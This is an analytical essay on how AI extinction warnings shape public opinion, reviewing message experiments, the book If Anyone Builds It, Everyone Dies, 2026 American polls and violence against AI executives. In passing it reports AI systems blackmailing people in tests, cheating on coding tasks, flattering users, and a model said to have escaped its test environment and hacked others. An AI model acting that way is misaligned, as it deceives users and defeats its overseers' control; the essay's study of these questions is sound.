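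The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's views of present harms, compared with reading nothing.

| Question about present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is AI of causing them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
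| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large would their impact be? (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, was still significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it goes against the distraction theory. The fall of 0.42 fits the theory, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Judging from the published statistics, a fall of more than about 0.2 points in that experiment is unlikely. Participants in every group also thought present harms more likely than extinction.

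This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about politics, where dangers compete for limited money and time. A parliamentary committee has to choose which danger to investigate first, whereas someone filling in a questionnaire can rate them all highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, also concludes that the experiments do not show how extinction stories affect funding and regulators' attention.

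Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development. The signatures would have been a useful measure of action, but they discuss only perceptions of risk in their article.

### Why extinction came last in a message test

Warnings about extinction do badly when people have to choose between warnings about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling.

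Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

This method is good at ranking messages because respondents cannot call all of them compelling. But some theme has to come last, even if every message would move people to act or none would. The test had no group that read only about extinction and no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether an extinction message is better or worse than silence. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured preferences between messages, not whether people took these actions. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with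 political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the mental health theme's overall result. Without it, people would have picked the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. The extinction theme might also have done better with different wording, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

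Trippenbach and colleagues' first explanation for the poor result is that people avoid thinking about death. They rely on *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. On this view, a stark warning that everyone will die may catch people's attention, but they will then dismiss it. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and did not test it.

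Their results fit the explanation poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than those about inequality and mental health. In focus groups on the second most successful theme, children, participants kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. If thoughts of death made people turn away, messages on both themes should have done worse. Weapons of mass destruction threaten the reader too, so the success of those messages is hard to explain even if people find their own death harder to think about than a stranger's.

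Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid progress in AI seem unrealistic, and that they have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. They use the second idea to explain why *The Day After* affected audiences in 1983, when many people remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This distinction is sensible, but it makes familiarity the important factor rather than reminders of death, since nuclear war also reminds people of death. They also overstate how much the film mobilised the public, because most studies found that it left views on policy unchanged.

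Other experiments give the idea of familiarity some support:

- *Individual victims.* In a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, every story about harm from AI raised concern. Stories about identifiable victims raised it more than stories built on statistics, apparently because they were more vivid.
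- *The reader's own life.* Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write a story with an AI system about their own life under a different policy future. Compared with reading a short description, this raised support for satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. Neither topic involved extinction.
- *A real incident.* In July and August 2026, a research firm tested messages on focus groups of liberals and conservatives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

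The focus groups are the most relevant to AI catastrophe but provide the weakest evidence. The firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, including outside testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This finding bears on whether people need to hear about extinction at all.

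Trippenbach and colleagues similarly propose that campaigners talk about jobs and children, then press for measures such as independent audits and safety tests, which might also reduce the risk of extinction. They admit that such a campaign could produce only parental controls on chatbots.

### A test that would isolate despair

Campaigners already argue about hopeless language. The essay *Defeatism as disempowerment*, for example, urges people who discuss the dangers of AI to build collective action rather than rule it out. But no published experiment appears to have compared two warnings about AI that differ only in whether they say action would help. Comparing Yudkowsky's article with a calmer one would not isolate the effect of hopelessness, because the two would also differ in author, style, proposed remedy and the probability of doom they give.

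In a fair test, two groups would read the same evidence from the same expert, with the same p(doom) of 90 per cent, and only the ending would differ. In an invented example, the alarm version ends: "Governments will probably not agree to halt this technology. If they did, we would very likely survive." The despair version ends: "Governments will probably not agree to halt this technology. If they did, we would die anyway, and nothing else would save us."

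The researchers would have to choose the probabilities behind these endings so that p(doom) stays the same. If *t* is the chance of a halt, *w* the chance of extinction with a halt and *n* the chance without one, then p(doom) is *tw* + (1 − *t*)*n*. Suppose a halt has a 10 per cent chance of happening. In the alarm version, extinction could then have a 9 per cent chance with a halt and a 99 per cent chance without one, because 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90. In the despair version, both chances are 90 per cent. The chance of extinction without a halt has to be slightly higher in the alarm version, because otherwise the possibility of a successful halt would bring p(doom) below 90 per cent.

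A second pair of messages with a p(doom) of 30 per cent would separate hopelessness from high risk:

| Message | p(doom) | Extinction without a halt | Extinction with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, action helps | 90% | 99% | 9% |
| High risk, action is useless | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Lower risk, action helps | 30% | 33% | 3% |
| Lower risk, action is useless | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If hopelessness discourages people, those who read that action is useless should do less than those who read that a halt would work, whether the stated risk is 30 or 90 per cent. If a high p(doom) discourages people by itself, then among those told that a halt would work, people given a risk of 90 per cent should do less than people given 30 per cent. Both could be true. One more group should read only the figure of 90 per cent, and another should read something unrelated, for comparison.

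Afterwards, researchers should ask everyone to estimate p(doom) overall, with a halt and without one. Some readers of the despair message will not believe that a halt is useless, and some may decide that the expert is exaggerating and lower their p(doom). Roniger's results suggest measuring credibility too. Researchers should also ask how distressed people feel, because distress may affect people differently depending on whether they think action can work. *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026) reports earlier findings that anger or distress can motivate action when people believe they can succeed and lead to withdrawal when they think action is futile.

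Support for a halt would be a poor main outcome, because someone persuaded that a halt is useless has good reason to oppose it even if they haven't lost heart. Researchers would learn more by offering participants the chance to donate part of their payment, write to a representative about any AI policy, or sign up for a course on AI safety. They could then count how many attended the course and how many were still involved a year later.

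The general public is also the wrong group for studying recruitment. The only message test on potential recruits seems to be a pilot in which Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductory readings about AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones. Two of the unpopular readings were probably the most direct about extinction, but at least one was also very long, which may explain its low rating. The ratings also don't show whether a reading would make a researcher change jobs.

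A test on computer science students would be feasible but would need a large sample. If 20 per cent of those who read the alarm message signed up for a course, researchers would need about 900 students per message to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 15 per cent. If only 4 per cent signed up, researchers would need about 5,300 per message to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 3 per cent. Measuring morale among people already working on AI safety would require a separate study, and there may be too few of them to detect anything but a large effect.

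Researchers could use real experts' views, because AI researchers disagree about both p(doom) and what would reduce it. Telling students that nothing can save them is still ethically awkward, especially if some then abandon a career they would have valued. Participants should eventually read the opposing view, but if they read it on the same day, the follow-up a year later would no longer measure the effect of the despair message alone.

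## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the public reaction

In September 2025, MIRI's new message to the public came out as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anybody creates a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They define a superintelligence as a machine that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. They call for an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

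As Kraus summarises the book's argument, engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave. A system trained to succeed will pursue goals, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win, but those goals may differ from the ones its makers intended. In the same way, evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but people ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans and would defeat them as easily as a modern army would defeat cavalry from 1825.

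### Is the book a message of despair?

The title is a conditional warning, although it sounds despairing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes this line in its review and notes that one of the last chapters is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Yudkowsky and Soares also write on the book's website that "it's not too late to change course".

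The book is an unusually strong alarm message. It puts the chance of extinction close to 100 per cent if companies carry on, and says that a halt could prevent it. If readers believe both claims, almost nothing they could do would matter more than bringing about a halt.

The book's message is closer to despair for anyone who wants to solve the problem through technical research. Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment is "not surmountable" with anything like humanity's current knowledge and skill. A student who believes them has little reason to go into alignment research but a strong reason to campaign for a treaty, so the book could shift recruitment from research to advocacy.

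The message is also more hopeful if governments are likely to agree to a halt. Yudkowsky's earlier remark that a newspaper columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI suggests he doubted they would. If a halt would certainly save the columnist and nothing else could, that figure implies a one in 200 chance of a halt. Someone who had heard the remark could read the book's call for a treaty as a formality.

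The Ethics Unwrapped reviewers show how an alarming message can leave people with little hope. They declined to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because experts disagree. They agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that psychological factors, such as the lure of money and excessive optimism, were driving the industry recklessly forward, but they had less hope than the two writers that anyone could delay superintelligence. In Witte's terms, they doubted response efficacy, and the book's explanation of why companies will not stop may have added to that doubt.

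### Does certainty cost credibility?

The book became a New York Times bestseller and made the New Yorker's and the Guardian's lists of the best books of 2025. Not all of its admirers shared its certainty. In endorsements that Yudkowsky and Soares published, Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, wrote that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" lead to annihilation, and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, recommended the book as an account of the risks that AI "could pose". In a sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong, one reader agreed with the thesis but wanted to put "probably" before "dies". Endorsers are not a fair sample of readers, but these examples suggest that people can find the warning useful without accepting the forecast.

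Kraus thinks the book's confidence is premature, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over, or how the world will change before anyone builds one. In the book's main scenario, a company tests its system carelessly, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects AI of causing a plague. Kraus finds this implausible because job losses, scams and other visible disruption could alarm people much earlier. Yet Kraus does not conclude that the danger is small, and says even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

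If so, Yudkowsky and Soares could have made a case for caution without claiming near-certainty. But they want governments to give up a technology that might cure diseases and make people rich, and that is harder to justify if the risk is 5 per cent than if it is 95 per cent. A more hedged book might have persuaded more readers that AI is dangerous and fewer that all work on superintelligence must stop.

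Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work, are harsher in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and make no predictions testable on existing systems. The book's online appendix cites cases of AI systems blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices. The appendix also dismisses friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because developers train chatbots to seem friendly. Today's systems can hardly prove a theory wrong if their bad behaviour supports it and their good behaviour barely counts against it.

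This is a good objection to near-certainty, but it does not show that the danger is low, since a theory can be hard to test and still be true. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, as "AGI Ruin" did, that tests on weak systems cannot settle the matter. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many intermediate stages in which it can resist control in some situations but not others, and that engineers will learn from their mistakes during those stages.

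Readers who cannot test a forecast may judge the forecaster instead. Two readers commenting on a repost of the essay raised financial interests, which don't help to settle how dangerous AI is. One found it hard to trust people whose business depends on AI progress. The other pointed out that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and depends on donors who fear extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of alarmism in a chapter called "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist". They argue that people have often played down catastrophic risks, and that when authorities insist a disaster cannot happen, people struggle to believe in it even after it has begun. Their examples include Chernobyl and the Titanic. These cases show that a warning can sound absurd and be right, but they leave out predicted disasters that never came, such as the ice-free Arctic that Roger Hallam forecast for 2022. Yudkowsky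 and Soares are confident about what superintelligence would do but not about when it will arrive, so they have not set a deadline that could pass and discredit them.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a hedged version of the book would persuade more people. Readers in Roniger's study found the fearful article the least credible, but it raised their sense of risk the most, so a message can lose some credibility and still have a large effect.

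The book's effect on recruitment is equally uncertain. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* invites readers to sign up for a summary and news about AI safety as an easy first step. Applications to MATS rose by about half from the summer before publication to the summer after, but they had already been rising, and AI had also become much more capable.

### American opinion in late 2026

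In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Politico poll two weeks earlier also found that a majority, 63 per cent, worried about human extinction (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026; Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

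The worry about AI may not be due to the book, which had come out a year before, because some polls found just as much worry in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* describes one of these polls, a YouGov survey of voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank.

| Date | Poll | What people said | Share |
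|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | They were concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| August 2023 | YouGov, for the think tank | AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence | 76% |
| September 2026 | Politico | They feared AI could end humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | They were concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The pollsters asked different questions, and it is easier to agree that AI *could* threaten humanity than to worry that it *will* end it. The table therefore doesn't reliably show a change in concern, whether the 27-percentage-point rise from the first row to the last or the slight fall from the second row to the last.

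People's answers about extinction are also somewhat inconsistent. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 43 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66 per cent were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Naming a cause seems to make people more worried. A quarter were concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity. Some of Quinnipiac's 73 per cent may therefore have been agreeing that the danger sounded bad, without having thought much about it before.

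The best evidence of rising concern comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. This difference suggests that the warnings did not simply frighten everyone who heard them.

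Party politics could explain the difference. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, so Americans who dislike him may have become more suspicious of AI, and his supporters less so. Liberals may also have heard more of the warnings or found them easier to believe. YouGov's two readings are more than three years apart, so they cannot show whether the change came before or after the book.

Several things besides the book could have raised concern by September 2026:

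- *Warnings from inside the companies.* Early that month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague agreed publicly, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Quinnipiac carried out its poll after warnings about rogue AI agents.
- *Jobs.* The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, as GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports.
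- *Data centres.* Local anger about the buildings that house AI computers had grown enough by August to worry Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own, so the poll gives little sign that the book's scenario was their main worry. Fifty-three per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March despite the September warnings. That question was not about extinction, but the result suggests that the warnings did not make people gloomier about AI in general.

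*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC, a polling centre, carried out in late September. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast, but the share was higher among Democrats (76 per cent) than Republicans (54 per cent). This view may not have been new, since 72 per cent of voters in the think tank's August 2023 poll already wanted to slow AI down.

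*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The size of the gap depends on the wording. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

The mood was more positive outside the United States. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. People who like AI can still support a treaty, but American worry alone would not produce the worldwide halt called for in the book.

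### Worried, but not resigned

In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans said companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development, and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. At least 59 per cent must therefore have held both views. This suggests that most of those who were concerned were not fatalists, who would presumably see little point in regulating AI. It does not show that they would do anything themselves.

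Fewer people wanted anything close to the book's remedy. Quinnipiac found that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. So at least 43 per cent of Americans were worried about human survival but did not want companies to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it.

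Support for slowing AI development may not depend much on frightening people. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57 per cent when the question gave no arguments, 61 per cent when it mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60 per cent when it also gave the critics' reply. About 330 people answered each question, so chance could easily explain these differences.

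Americans had less faith in the people who would have to act. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of it. People can think safety standards would work and still doubt that anyone will introduce them. None of these pollsters seems to have asked whether people thought a catastrophe could be avoided, which would have been the best question for detecting despair.

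### What governments and companies did

By September 2026, calls for a slowdown were no longer coming mainly from campaigners. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), leaders of companies that build the most advanced models wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. These proposals were much milder than a treaty banning superintelligence, and supporting them did not require believing that extinction was nearly certain.

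Trump resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. The atomic scientists had faced a similar problem with the Soviet Union. Competition with China would have been a reason to press ahead even without extinction warnings, so Trump's objection does not show that the warnings backfired.

On 29 September, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. It does not halt work on superintelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

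The two main polls cannot have prompted the accord, since Quinnipiac published its results the next day and AP-NORC in October. Earlier polls, the approaching midterm elections and warnings from company insiders could all have contributed. Companies may also have preferred voluntary commitments to laws. The book had helped to keep extinction in the news, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced the signatories.

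Yudkowsky and Soares expected public alarm to achieve little, because "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", while Kraus thought that it could lead governments to act. The accord partly supports both views. The government responded, but with voluntary audits at a time when 86 per cent of the public favoured compulsory standards.

Some people in the industry argue that governments should not base policy on predictions of doom. Barnett and colleagues compare the book's methods to theology and call its ideas a poor basis for public policy. Their company would probably have opposed a ban on superintelligence however politely anyone proposed it, but a more cautious book would have been harder for them to dismiss as an extreme claim with weak evidence.

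### Desperation and the attack at Sam Altman's home

Critics of despair usually worry that it makes people passive, but the LessWrong post *Death and Desperation* raised the concern that Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" was making some vulnerable people desperate. The community encourages its members to "do something", which usually means taking up research. But people who think their families are about to die might come to see violence as their only hope, even if it would probably fail. The writer was most concerned about people who were lonely or depressed, or who dreamed of saving humanity.

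Early readers voted the post down, though one commenter then supported it for raising an important point. Commenters offered few ideas beyond helping vulnerable members and giving them useful things to do. Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 against using approaching doom to justify unethical schemes.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal article (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), reports that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson. Officers found a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. The man pleaded not guilty.

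In June, police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack, in case the suspect had help, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). New details about the suspect's mental health emerged at a July court appearance, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

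If the document is the suspect's, it is strong evidence of hostility towards the AI industry, but it does not establish that messages of doom caused the attack. A person who fears extinction may also have other grievances or be mentally ill, and may have picked up the fear from company leaders, journalists or friends rather than from a campaigner. Blaming despair in particular would also require evidence that the attacker had given up on lawful ways of preventing a catastrophe. A court may establish some of this, but its task is to decide guilt rather than to trace which book or post changed someone's mind.

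Ellis and colleagues link the wider rise in threats to growing opposition to AI, which has many causes. One man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees over a supposed theft. Five days after the attack on Altman's house, another man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. That incident ended without violence or an arrest.

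The fear behind the LessWrong post is still reasonable, although someone who believed that nothing could prevent extinction might carry out such an attack for revenge but would have no strategic reason to. The more dangerous belief is that everyone will die soon and that violence might prevent it but ordinary politics cannot. An alarm message can encourage that belief if its remedy seems out of reach, as a worldwide treaty may well seem to a frightened person acting alone.

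Surveys and message experiments are almost useless for measuring the risk that a message will drive someone to violence. If a message reached a million people and drove one of them to violence, somebody could die, but no poll would detect the change.
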